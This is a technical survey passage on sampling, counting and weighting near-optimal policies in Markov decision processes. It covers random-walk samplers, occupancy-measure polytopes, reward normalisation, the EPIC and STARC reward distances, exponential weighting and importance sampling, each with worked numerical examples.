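A Markov chain sampler starts from one good policy and changes it a little at a time. At each step, it picks a state and an action at random and switches the policy to that action in that state if the resulting policy would still be good. Otherwise, it leaves the policy as it is. Each change is exactly as likely as its reverse, so if the sampler can reach every good policy, it spends equal time at each in the long run. It needs no counts and rejects single changes rather than whole policies. The mixing time is how long the sampler has to run before it is almost equally likely to be at any good policy.

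For knapsack problems, each step of the random walk adds or removes one item. According to Jin and colleagues, Dyer and others could prove in 1993 only that the time needed was at most roughly exponential in the square root of the number of items, n. Morris and Sinclair later proved that it was polynomial, which gave the first efficient method for approximate knapsack counting, with a running time of about n^4.5 for a fixed accuracy. A random walk is therefore an efficient sampler in the MDPs from the subset-sum proof.

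In any discounted MDP, the walk can reach every near-optimal policy. If a policy isn't optimal in every state, changing its action in some single state raises its value there without lowering it anywhere else. A series of such changes leads to a policy that is optimal everywhere without falling below the threshold. Single changes also connect the policies that are optimal everywhere. However, only a few policies may connect two large groups of good policies.

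Suppose the agent first chooses between two corridors of 30 states each, with a prize at the end of both. In every corridor state, one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode with nothing. A good policy must move forward in every state of the corridor it uses and can do anything in the other. There are 2³¹, or about two billion, good policies, half for each corridor. The walk can change the agent's first choice only when the policy also moves forward throughout the unused corridor, as about one good policy in a billion does. It must then pick the first state from the 61 states and the other action from the two available. On average, it switches corridors once in about 130 billion steps.

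Before the walk switches corridors, it moves freely among a billion policies, so the sample may look varied even though every policy in it uses the same corridor. Someone who knew the layout could choose the corridor by coin toss and then sample the rest of the policy, or add a step to the walk that swaps the two corridors. In an unfamiliar task, people may not know which steps to add. Starting several walks from very different policies can reveal the problem, but only if a good policy from each group is already available.

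The Metropolis algorithm is a version of this walk for policies with unequal weights. It always accepts a change to a policy with a higher weight, and accepts a change to one with a lower weight with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. *CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) uses it to find varied policies for the same task. Policies with higher returns get more weight, so the sampler does not aim to draw uniformly from a near-optimal set. The walk also moves through the parameters of a small neural network with eight hidden units, rather than through a table of actions.

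At each step, their program adds random noise to the network's parameters, then compares the old and new networks over 20 episodes each. The plain version learned to balance a pole on a cart in a run of 200 steps. In a run of 500, it reached an average return of −80 on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, where the best known program scores −40. But the networks it kept were highly correlated, partly because later ones were scaled copies of earlier ones. On a small grid and on Cliff, where the agent has to walk past a drop, the program got stuck on networks that repeated one action forever. These tasks deduct a point for every step the agent takes, so until a policy reaches the goal, its return doesn't show whether it is getting closer.

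Alami Chehboune and colleagues therefore added a second network that learns to predict the agent's next state, and rewarded policies for reaching states it predicted poorly. They also penalised large parameters. With these changes, the method solved both tasks, and the networks it kept were less correlated. In a plot of the states that 100 successful policies visited, the shortest paths were the most common, but a noticeable share of visits were to states off these paths. Since the agent loses a point for every step, policies that take longer paths are near-optimal at best.

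These results are evidence of variety but not of correct sampling. Alami Chehboune and colleagues treat the low rate of rejected steps as a sign of efficiency, but a walk with very small steps also has few rejections and may take a long time to move far from its starting point. The predictor keeps learning while the walk runs, which keeps changing the weights, so the walk has no fixed distribution to converge to. Alami Chehboune and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is harder in high dimensions.

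### Sampling plans in compact tasks

In compact tasks without randomness, a program can sometimes count and sample plans instead of policies. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) consider all plans up to a given length, which is at most polynomial in the size of the description. Speck and others proved in 2020 that counting these plans is #P-complete. Deciding whether a certain action appears in some but not all of them is an easier problem, which is NP-complete.

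The program Planalyst first translates the task into a logical formula with a yes-or-no variable for every feature and action at every step. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one plan. Planalyst then compiles the formula into a d-DNNF, a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which no two branches of an "or" can be true together and the branches of an "and" share no variables. It can therefore count the solutions by adding the branches' counts at each "or" and multiplying them at each "and", with an adjustment for variables that a branch leaves out.

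To draw a plan uniformly, a program starts at the top of the circuit and, at each "or", picks a branch with probability proportional to its count. This is the same method as counting completions, with the counts stored in the circuit. Drawing is fast once the circuit exists, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula.

Speck and colleagues tested Planalyst on 1,094 tasks from planning competitions, with limits of 30 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory per task. They compared it with K* and SymK, two planners that generate the plans one by one. The table gives the number of tasks in which each program managed to count the plans.

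| Maximum length of a plan | Planalyst | K* | SymK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference length | 335 | 351 | 309 |
| 1.1 times that length | 300 | 289 | 231 |
| 1.2 times | 251 | 212 | 173 |
| 1.5 times | 170 | 112 | 91 |

The reference length is the best bound that Speck and colleagues could collect from public records and competition-winning planners. Looser limits admit more plans, in some tasks more than 10²¹, which increases the advantage of counting plans over listing them. But Planalyst succeeded in only 31% of the tasks at the tightest limit and 16% at the loosest. Speck and colleagues don't report separate results for sampling because they consider the computation it requires negligible once the circuit exists.

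Sampling plans uniformly does not sample policies uniformly. On the ten-cell floor, there are 216 plans of at most seven moves, if moves into walls count. Only five of them (2%) take the shortest time. Most of the others take different actions in the same cell, after either returning to it or bumping into a wall. A policy can't do this, because it always takes the same action in the same state. Policies can produce only 15 different routes of at most seven moves, and five of these (33%) are shortest. Of the 5,760 policies that take those 15 routes, 5,120 (89%) take a shortest one, because shorter routes leave more cells unvisited, and a policy can take any action in those cells without changing its route.

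### Stochastic policies as points in a polytope

For stochastic policies, it is possible to avoid the problem of narrow connections by describing each policy by what the agent does over time rather than by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the discounted frequency with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

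The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. A set of non-negative numbers d(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy if it satisfies one equation for each state:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) P₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The equation means that the agent's visits to a state must match its arrivals there. To recover the policy, we divide d(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s. This works in every state the agent visits. In other states, the policy can choose any action.

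These conditions are all linear, so the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. On the ten-cell floor, all 1,024 policies that follow the same shortest route correspond to a single point.

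The discounted total of rewards is also linear in d, because it equals Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) divided by 1 − γ. Requiring a policy to be within ε of optimal therefore adds one more linear inequality, and the part of the polytope that satisfies it is also convex.

The two-corridor task shows why this description helps. One policy uses the left corridor and chooses the wrong action everywhere in the right one, and another does the reverse. Both always reach the prize. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses the correct action half the time in every corridor state and reaches the prize about once in a billion episodes. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that picks either corridor with equal probability and never makes a mistake, because neither measure includes visits to the corridor its policy doesn't use. Every point on the line between the two measures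 corresponds to an optimal policy, and a walk through the polytope can move directly along that line.

One such walk, hit-and-run, picks a random direction from its current point, finds where the line in that direction leaves the slice on either side, and jumps to a random point between the two ends. Its mixing time grows roughly as the cube of the dimension if the slice is first rescaled so that it isn't too elongated. Linear programming can supply a starting point. So for any explicitly described MDP, a program can sample near-optimal occupancy measures almost uniformly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

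This is consistent with the hardness result for deterministic policies, which lie at the corners of the polytope. Corners have no volume, so a uniform draw essentially never returns one, and the volume does not determine how many corners are near-optimal.

With S states and A actions, the polytope has up to S × (A − 1) dimensions. For the ten-by-ten grid, that is 300 dimensions, and cubing the dimension gives 27 million steps. At about 120,000 operations per step, the steps would take roughly an hour on a computer doing a billion operations per second, ignoring constant factors. For the warehouse robot with 30 yes-or-no features, the polytope has 3.2 billion dimensions, and the cube of that is about 3 × 10²⁸. Writing down a single occupancy measure would take 4.3 billion numbers. With 300 features, no computer could store even one occupancy measure.

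### Volume as a ranking

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, in *Policy Aggregation*, use the volume of the polytope to choose a policy for several people who want different things. For each person, they rank a policy by the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten doesn't change this rank, but it would give that person more influence if they added up everyone's rewards instead.

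There is provably always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, measured by volume. The polytope's centre of gravity is one such policy. Better compromises can be found by raising the rank required for every person as far as possible. Each rank requires computing a volume, which a randomised method by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan can approximate in polynomial time.

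In experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, an inspector monitored five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, which gives 243 states. The inspector had six actions. The researchers drew 500,000 random policies, computed each person's returns and fitted a curve to them instead of computing volumes. Drawing the policies and computing the returns took less than two hours for each version of the task, with 20 processes running in parallel. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the method produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the sum of rewards gave 0.44. Alamdari and colleagues don't say how they drew the random policies, and they write that the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of states and actions.

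### Uniform over occupancy measures or over action probabilities

Drawing the occupancy measures of stochastic policies uniformly gives different results from drawing their action probabilities uniformly. Suppose an agent enters a room with probability p and otherwise goes home, and the room offers two actions. On average, p is 1/2 if we draw action probabilities uniformly, but 2/3 if we draw occupancy measures uniformly. Policies that enter the room more often have more visits to divide between the two actions, so they take up more of the volume of the set of occupancy measures.

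With four actions in the room, the average rises to 4/5, even if all four have the same effect. In general, a uniform draw from the polytope weights each set of action probabilities by the product of the agent's visit frequencies in all states, each raised to the power A − 1, where A is the number of actions. It therefore favours policies that spread the agent's visits over many states.

A uniform draw from the near-optimal slice also returns mostly policies that barely qualify. Suppose a single state has 301 actions, one of which earns 1 and the rest nothing. The polytope has 300 dimensions, like that of the ten-by-ten grid. Policies that fall short of the optimum by less than 99% of the tolerance make up 0.99³⁰⁰ of the slice, or about 5%. The other 95% are almost as bad as the tolerance allows. Tightening the tolerance doesn't change these percentages.

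## Normalising rewards and returns

When a tolerance is stated in units of reward, the policies it admits depend on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. On the ten-cell floor, a tolerance of 0.1 admits only the 5,120 optimal policies. If the prize is worth 0.1 instead of 1, the optimal value drops to 0.0656 and the same tolerance admits all 1,048,576 policies, although the task is unchanged. The usual remedy is to divide each policy's value by the best achievable value. Normalising in this way makes tolerances comparable across tasks, but the best achievable value is usually unknown, and near-optimal policies are no easier to find, count or sample.

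### A scale from 0 to 1

The normalised value of a policy π is

N(π) = (V(π) − V_ref) / (V* − V_ref)

A policy with value V gets the normalised score (V − V_ref) / (V* − V_ref), where V* is the optimal value and V_ref is the value of a reference policy, such as one that acts at random. The reference policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the scores don't change.

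Normalised scores depend on the reference value. If the reference is the value of the worst policies on the ten-cell floor, which is 0, a policy that takes seven moves scores 0.81. If the reference is the value of an agent that picks a random action at every step, which is about 0.094, the same policy scores 0.78. A threshold of 0.8 therefore includes 5,760 policies with the first reference and 5,120 with the second.

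*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post about how to weigh several goals against each other, favours normalising by the gap between the best policy and a random one, but notes that "random policy" is not well defined. For example, on the floor, an agent that picks a new random action at every step eventually reaches the prize, but a deterministic policy drawn at random usually gets stuck, and the average value of such policies is only 0.0035.

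The worst policy is a less ambiguous reference, and the max-min method in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* uses the lowest value in this way. But then adding a worse way to fail raises the scores of other suboptimal policies. Suppose the optimum is 2, the worst value is 0 and a policy earns 1.5, for a score of 0.75. If adding a pit to the environment lowers the worst value to −8, the same policy scores 0.95.

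### What to use as the best value

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can earn more than 10. Suppose also that the true optimum is 2, the best return anyone has seen is 1.6, and the reference value is 0. The effect of a 90% threshold then depends heavily on the upper anchor, the value that the scale maps to 1.

| Upper anchor | Its value | 90% threshold | Policies admitted | Score of an optimal policy |
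| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True optimum | 2 | 1.8 | At least 90% of the optimum | 1 |
| Best return yet seen | 1.6 | 1.44 | At least 72% of the optimum | 1.25 |
| Bound from the largest reward | 10 | 9 | None | 0.2 |

The threshold has its intended meaning only if it is based on the true optimum. A program can compute that optimum in small tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language-model agent's moves in grid environments with those of an optimal policy. The share of moves that were optimal fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. A policy's share of optimal moves can differ greatly from its share of the optimal return. On the ten-cell floor, a policy that moves the agent up and down in the first column forever takes an optimal action half the time but earns no reward.

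The bound is trivial to calculate, but it counts the largest reward at every step. On the ten-cell floor, which has a single prize, the optimal value is only 6.6% of the bound.

Finding a good "best return yet seen" can take a lot of computation. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) used a score for how solvable a task is to test measures of difficulty that need less computation. For simple control tasks, they averaged the returns of 23 variants of learning algorithms and placed this average on a scale from the lowest return of any random policy to the highest return of any random policy or algorithm. For the random policies alone, they drew 56,000 neural networks and ran each for 1,000 episodes, or 56 million episodes per task.

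A second version of the normalised score uses the random policies' average return instead of the algorithms'. Across the benchmark tasks, the two versions had a correlation of only 0.139, so they don't measure the same thing despite being on the same scale.

This kind of anchor also changes when training finds a better policy. If a later run reaches 1.9 in the example above, the 90% threshold rises from 1.44 to 1.71, and a policy with a return of 1.5 no longer counts as near-optimal.

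The upper bound on the optimal return and the best return found so far together limit the fraction of the optimum that a policy can earn. With an upper bound of 10 and a best return of 1.6, a policy with a return of 1.5 earns between 15% and 94% of the optimum. More training can lower the 94% by finding a higher return, but it cannot raise the 15%, which requires a tighter upper bound.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a different upper anchor, the best return that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve. In one of its tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks have random errors. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. A model whose towers average 16.5 cm gets 60% of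 the possible gain over a random pair. If its measuring errors mean that it could average at most 17 cm, it scores 75% with the paper's anchor.

Everitt and colleagues estimate this limit without searching through policies. They ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, record its errors, and then simulate 10,000 choices by an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it believes are tallest. Most models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task. A model that measures badly can score 1 with mediocre towers, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that a policy is near-optimal. The method works only if the task splits into parts that researchers can test separately. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged the model's capabilities.

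### Changes of reward that keep the ranking

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode, the Φ of each new state is added at one step and subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on the start state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

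Adding a constant c to every step is a special case of shaping if the task never ends. Every value then rises by c/(1 − γ). If episodes end at different times, the constant can change the ranking, because longer episodes collect it more often. On the ten-cell floor, a policy that reaches the prize in T moves then has a value of

10c + 0.9^(T − 1) × (1 − 9c)

and one that never reaches it has a value of 10c. When c is above 1/9, the last factor is negative and the order reverses.

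| What the policy does | Original value | 0.2 added per move until the game ends | 0.2 added per step forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the prize in 5 moves | 0.656 | 1.475 | 2.656 |
| Reaches it in 7 moves | 0.531 | 1.575 | 2.531 |
| Reaches it in 9 moves | 0.430 | 1.656 | 2.430 |
| Never reaches it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If 0.2 is added to the reward for every move, the 1,042,812 policies that never reach the prize become the optimal ones. The policies return to their original ranking if the 0.2 is still added at each step after the game ends, or if the last move adds 2 instead of 0.2.

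When an action has random outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and this redistribution turns one into the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) relies on this earlier theorem.

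All these changes multiply the values by a positive number and add the same amount to each, so N(π) stays the same. A policy's value as a percentage of the optimum, however, changes when a constant is added. Suppose the optimum is 2, and an extra reward of 1 at every step adds 10 to the value of every policy. The optimum becomes 12 and a 90% threshold becomes 10.8, so policies originally worth 0.8, or 40% of the optimum, now meet the threshold. Subtracting the reference value prevents this.

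### EPIC and STARC

Programs often learn a reward function from human judgements or demonstrations, and researchers want to know how close it is to the intended one. They can train a policy on the learned rewards and see how well it does, but training is expensive, and a bad result may be the fault of the training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that compares the reward functions directly. It first standardises each one:

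C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn from chosen distributions. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over transitions drawn from a "coverage distribution". The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

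In one example from Gleave and colleagues, two reward functions for a small grid have the same optimal policy if the agent never slips. Their EPIC distance is still 0.27, because on a slippery grid only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits the loss from optimising one instead of the other. The limit can be very loose. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, it can be as large as the distance multiplied by 64,000 times the norm of the reward function, a measure of its overall size.

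The result also depends on which transitions the sample covers. In a maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a reward function that matched the true one except near a rarely visited "mirage" state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. With transitions from random play, its distance from the true rewards was 0.017, and with transitions from expert play it was 0.00005. Policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true rewards. Transitions from a mixture of random and expert play revealed the difference, giving a distance of 0.397.

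EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it may evaluate transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data. Their alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities, but Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect it.

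STARC is a family of distances that remove all the changes in the theorem by Skalse and Abate. One way to standardise the rewards is to fix any policy π and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where S′ is the random next state. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Dividing the result by a norm removes the scale, and the last step measures the distance between the two standardised reward functions.

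Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They also prove an upper limit on the loss. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max V₁ − min V₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where V₁ is the value under R₁, d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. If U × d is 0.05, for example, an optimal policy for R₂ scores at least 0.95 under R₁ on a scale from the worst policy to the best. Conversely, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least some other positive constant times the same range and distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

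EPIC lacks both guarantees. Its bound on the loss depends on the norm of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with the range of policy values, since losing 1 is serious if the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Changing the norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's standardisation to 0.052.

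The theorems apply to finite environments and exact distances. A program can compute these distances in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but in larger tasks it has to estimate them from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0. They estimated 1.7 for an opposite reward function, so the order was still right. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to cases where a program has sampled only a few of the possible transitions.

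STARC's guarantee helps someone who already has a good policy for one reward function and wants to use it for a similar one, but it doesn't identify good policies for either. On the ten-cell floor, moving right and moving up from the start cell are both optimal first moves, but if π acts at random, their standardised rewards are 0.027 and −0.008 respectively.

### The same policies on a new scale

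Making rewards comparable can help in training as well as in measurement. GRPO, a method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each question and standardises their rewards. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) examines questions that the model answers correctly with probability p, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With raw rewards, a lower bound on how much the model can learn from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 25 times as large at p = 50% as at 1%. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), approximately removes this difference. But the model still has to find a correct answer. At p = 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct ones, so the rewards within each of these groups are identical and standardising them has no effect on learning.

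Counting near-optimal policies also remains #P-hard in general after normalising, because each threshold on the normalised scale corresponds to one threshold on the original scale. For the same reason, finding a near-optimal policy or drawing one uniformly is the same problem on either scale. In the four-reward example, the best policy collects all 21 units of reward and the worst collects none, so both ends of the normalised scale are known immediately. The six near-optimal policies are those that score at least 13/21 on that scale.

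For their measure of goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera draw rewards from the range −1 to 1, since the scale doesn't affect which policies are optimal. They still had to solve half of their 10,000 randomly generated MDPs to get examples of optimal policies.

One kind of normalisation does make optimal policies obvious. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that reshape the rewards repeatedly until the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. An agent can then act optimally by always choosing an action with a reward of 0. On the ten-cell floor, shaping with the optimal values as the potential has this effect. Moving right or up from the start cell earns 0, and walking into a wall there earns −0.066. But this potential requires finding the optimal value of every cell, which is what value iteration does.

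## Weighting every policy by its performance

A normalised threshold still depends on the optimal value. An alternative is to average over all policies, giving each a weight that rises with its value. This requires neither the optimal value nor a tolerance, but someone has to choose how steeply the weights rise. In some tasks where counting near-optimal policies is #P-hard, sampling a policy in proportion to its weight takes only one coin toss per state. In other tasks, it is as hard as sampling from the near-optimal set.

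### Linear and exponential weights

Suppose we want to know how often good policies have a certain property, such as starting with "up". Let f(π) be 1 if the policy π has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(π) be its weight. The weighted average is

Σ_π w(π) f(π) / Z, where Z = Σ_π w(π)

Dividing by Z, the normalising sum, makes the weights add up to 1. If near-optimal policies have a weight of 1 before division and all others have 0, Z is the number of near-optimal policies, and the formula gives the ordinary average over them.

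Linear weighting uses w(π) = V(π), provided that no value is negative. Exponential weighting uses w(π) = exp(βV(π)), where a larger inverse temperature β favours higher values more strongly. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes exponential weights as the basis of the prevailing approach to "planning as inference", which treats the search for a good policy as statistical inference. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) applies them to deterministic policies and interprets reward size as strength of preference. If two policies differ only slightly in return, the preference between them is then weak, and both keep a substantial share of the weight.

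When β is 0, every policy has a weight of 1, so the distribution is uniform over all policies. As β grows, the weight of any suboptimal policy shrinks towards zero relative to that of an optimal one. All optimal policies have the same weight, so the distribution approaches the uniform distribution over them. The table shows how the weight divides on the ten-cell floor.

| Weighting | Reach the prize in 5 moves | Reach it in 7 or 9 moves | Never reach it |
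| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, β = 0 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 99.4% |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 11.5% | 0.8% | 87.8% |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 75.5% | 2.7% | 21.8% |
| Exponential, β = 20 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Linear | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% |

At β = 10, policies that start with "up" have 22% of the weight. They are 20% of the optimal policies and 25% of all policies.

Linear weighting works well here only because the policies that fail earn exactly 0. If every policy earned an extra 1, the share of the optimal policies would fall from 90.8% to 0.8%. Exponential weights don't have this problem, because adding a constant to every policy's reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. They still depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

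Exponential weights also change only slightly when the rewards change slightly. Xu and Rivera point out that when two routes are equally good, a tiny change to the rewards on one can rule out half of the optimal policies. With exponential weights at β = 10, a change that moves each policy's value by at most 0.001 changes each weight by at most about 1%.

### Weights that factor by state

In the four-reward example, where a good policy misses at most 8 of the 21 units of reward, suppose we weight each policy by exp(0.5 × total reward collected). A policy's value is a quarter of its total reward, so the inverse temperature is 2.

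The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight has a separate factor for each state: exp(0.5u) if the policy collects the reward u, and 1 if it doesn't. The normalising sum is a product too:

Z = (1 + e^1.5)(1 + e^2.5)(1 + e^3)(1 + e^3.5)

A program can therefore draw a policy by tossing one weighted coin per state. The policy collects the reward of 3 with probability 82%, the 5 with 92%, the 6 with 95% and the 7 with 97%. A hundred rewards would need a hundred coin tosses, however many digits the rewards had, even though counting the near-optimal policies exactly is #P-hard for such tasks.

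About 98% of the weight falls on the six good policies, compared with 37.5% if we draw uniformly from all 16 policies. But about 70% falls on the optimal policy alone, which would have only a one-in-six chance of being picked in a uniform draw from the good policies. Five of the six good policies (83%) collect the 7, compared with 97% of the weighted draws.

A gentler weighting doesn't remove the discrepancy. If we replace the 0.5 with 0.23, 67% of the weighted draws collect the 3 and 83% collect the 7, which is about the same as for the good policies. However, 76% of the draws collect the 5, compared with 67% of the good policies. No single multiplier matches all four rewards, because choices in different states are independent under the weighting but not under the tolerance.

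We could discard the bad policies and correct for the weights to get a uniform sample, as with approximate counts. But with the original multiplier of 0.5, this would keep fewer than 8% of the draws, while plain rejection sampling keeps 37.5%, so weighting doesn't make it easier to get a uniform sample here.

### When later choices affect earlier ones

The weights factor in the four-reward example because the agent's action in one state never affects the value of an action in another. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a mountain race where it does affect that value. A runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both paths later fork. On the ridge, one branch leads to a certain win and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches give a 75% chance of winning.

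The race has eight deterministic policies, because a policy specifies an action at the start and at both forks. Of the four that start on the ridge, two win with certainty and two end in the chasm. The other four win 75% of the time. The best policies take the ridge, but linear weighting gives it only 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, of the weight, because half of the policies that start there fail. Exponential weighting favours the ridge only if β is above about 2.4.

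At β = 4, policies that start on the ridge get 58% of the weight, and 98% of that weight goes to those that then choose the right branch at the fork. Policies that start in the forest never reach the fork. Their action there doesn't matter, so only 50% of their weight goes to those that would choose the right branch. A sampler therefore can't choose the actions separately. If it drew each action independently with the correct overall frequency, 13% of its policies would lead into the chasm instead of 1%.

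Policies are easier to sample with linear weights. Suppose the agent never returns to a state and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. A program can then draw a successful episode from an agent that acts at random, fix the policy's actions along that episode and choose its other actions at random. This draws each policy with a probability proportional to its value, in time polynomial in the number of states. Karwowski and Douglas get the same 40% for the ridge by conditioning a random runner on winning. They call this behaviour incoherent because the runner makes its first choice as if it will pick a branch at random later, but a runner who conditions on winning at every step never takes the branch to the chasm.

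For exponential weights, no efficient sampler can work on every MDP unless NP equals RP. In the task with jobs and workshops, an optimal policy has value 1, while a policy that fails at even one of the m jobs has value at most 1 − 1/m. A sufficiently high β therefore leaves almost no weight on the suboptimal policies, even though they far outnumber the optimal ones. In the example with three workshops, β = 26 leaves them less than 1% of the weight. The β needed grows only polynomially with the size of the task, so an efficient sampler for exponential weights would also draw optimal policies almost uniformly, which is NP-hard in this family of tasks.

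### One good policy in a billion

Suppose that a task has 2³⁰ policies, about a billion, of which one has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0.01. Under linear weighting, the good policy's share is

1 / (1 + 0.01 × (2³⁰ − 1)) ≈ 10⁻⁷

Suppose one policy is good and a billion others are bad. Even if the good policy gets a hundred times the weight of each bad one, a weighted average reflects the bad policies almost entirely.

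Exponential weighting gives the good policy half of the weight when exp(0.99β) is about 2³⁰, which requires an inverse temperature β of about 21. At β = 10, the good policy's share is only 0.002%, and at β = 30 it is above 99.98%. So β has to be roughly the logarithm of the number of bad policies per good one, divided by the gap in value. Choosing β therefore requires knowing or guessing how rare and how good the best policies are, which is much the same information needed to choose a threshold.

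Even with the right β, we still have to find the good policy. At β = 21, we would draw it half the time if we could sample from the weighted distribution. But as in the hidden-action tasks, we can't tell from bad policies alone whether a good one exists.

### Importance sampling

When a program can't draw from the weighted distribution directly, it can draw from an easier one and correct for the difference. This method, importance sampling, might draw N policies uniformly, compute the weight of each, and then take the weighted average over the sample. Its accuracy depends on how evenly the weight is spread over the sample. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

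(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size is N if all N weights are equal. It falls to nearly 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined, because the average then depends almost entirely on one policy.

With the weights from the four-reward example, 1,000 uniform draws have an effective sample size of about 120. If the task had 25 copies of each reward, it would have 100 states, and the losses from the 25 groups of four states would multiply. An effective sample size of 1 would then require about 9 × 10²² uniform draws. The weights would still factor, however, so 100 coin tosses would produce an exact draw.

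*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this loss to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the one that supplies the draws. Importance sampling is sure to be accurate if the number of draws is well above the factor by which the effective sample size shrinks, though it can sometimes succeed with fewer. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that in a fairly general setting the number needed is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a policy's probabilities under the two distributions. The cut-off is fairly sharp, in that importance sampling fails with far fewer draws and succeeds with far more. For the task with 100 states, exp(D) is about 3 × 10¹⁸, which is still too many to draw.

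The effective sample size can also be misleading when a sample has missed the important policies. In the task with one good policy in a billion, a million uniform draws have a 99.9% chance of containing only bad policies. The weights are then all equal, so the effective sample size is a million, the maximum. Yet at β = 21, the weighted average omits the good policy, which should carry about half the total weight.

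*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions tempering to bring the two distributions closer together. A program can raise β in small steps and start each step from the policies found in the previous one. This helps if moderately good policies resemble very good ones. It doesn't help in the task with a single good policy, because all the other policies have the same value, so their values don't show which are closer to the good one. The Markov chain samplers from the section on uniform draws have the same problem.

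Tolpin instead trains a program to propose promising actions. It builds several policies at once while playing episodes, and repeatedly copies those that are doing well and drops those that are doing badly. To keep the comparison fair, a policy has to repeat its earlier action if an episode returns to a state. All the policies also face the same random events, so that differences in their weights reflect their choices rather than luck.

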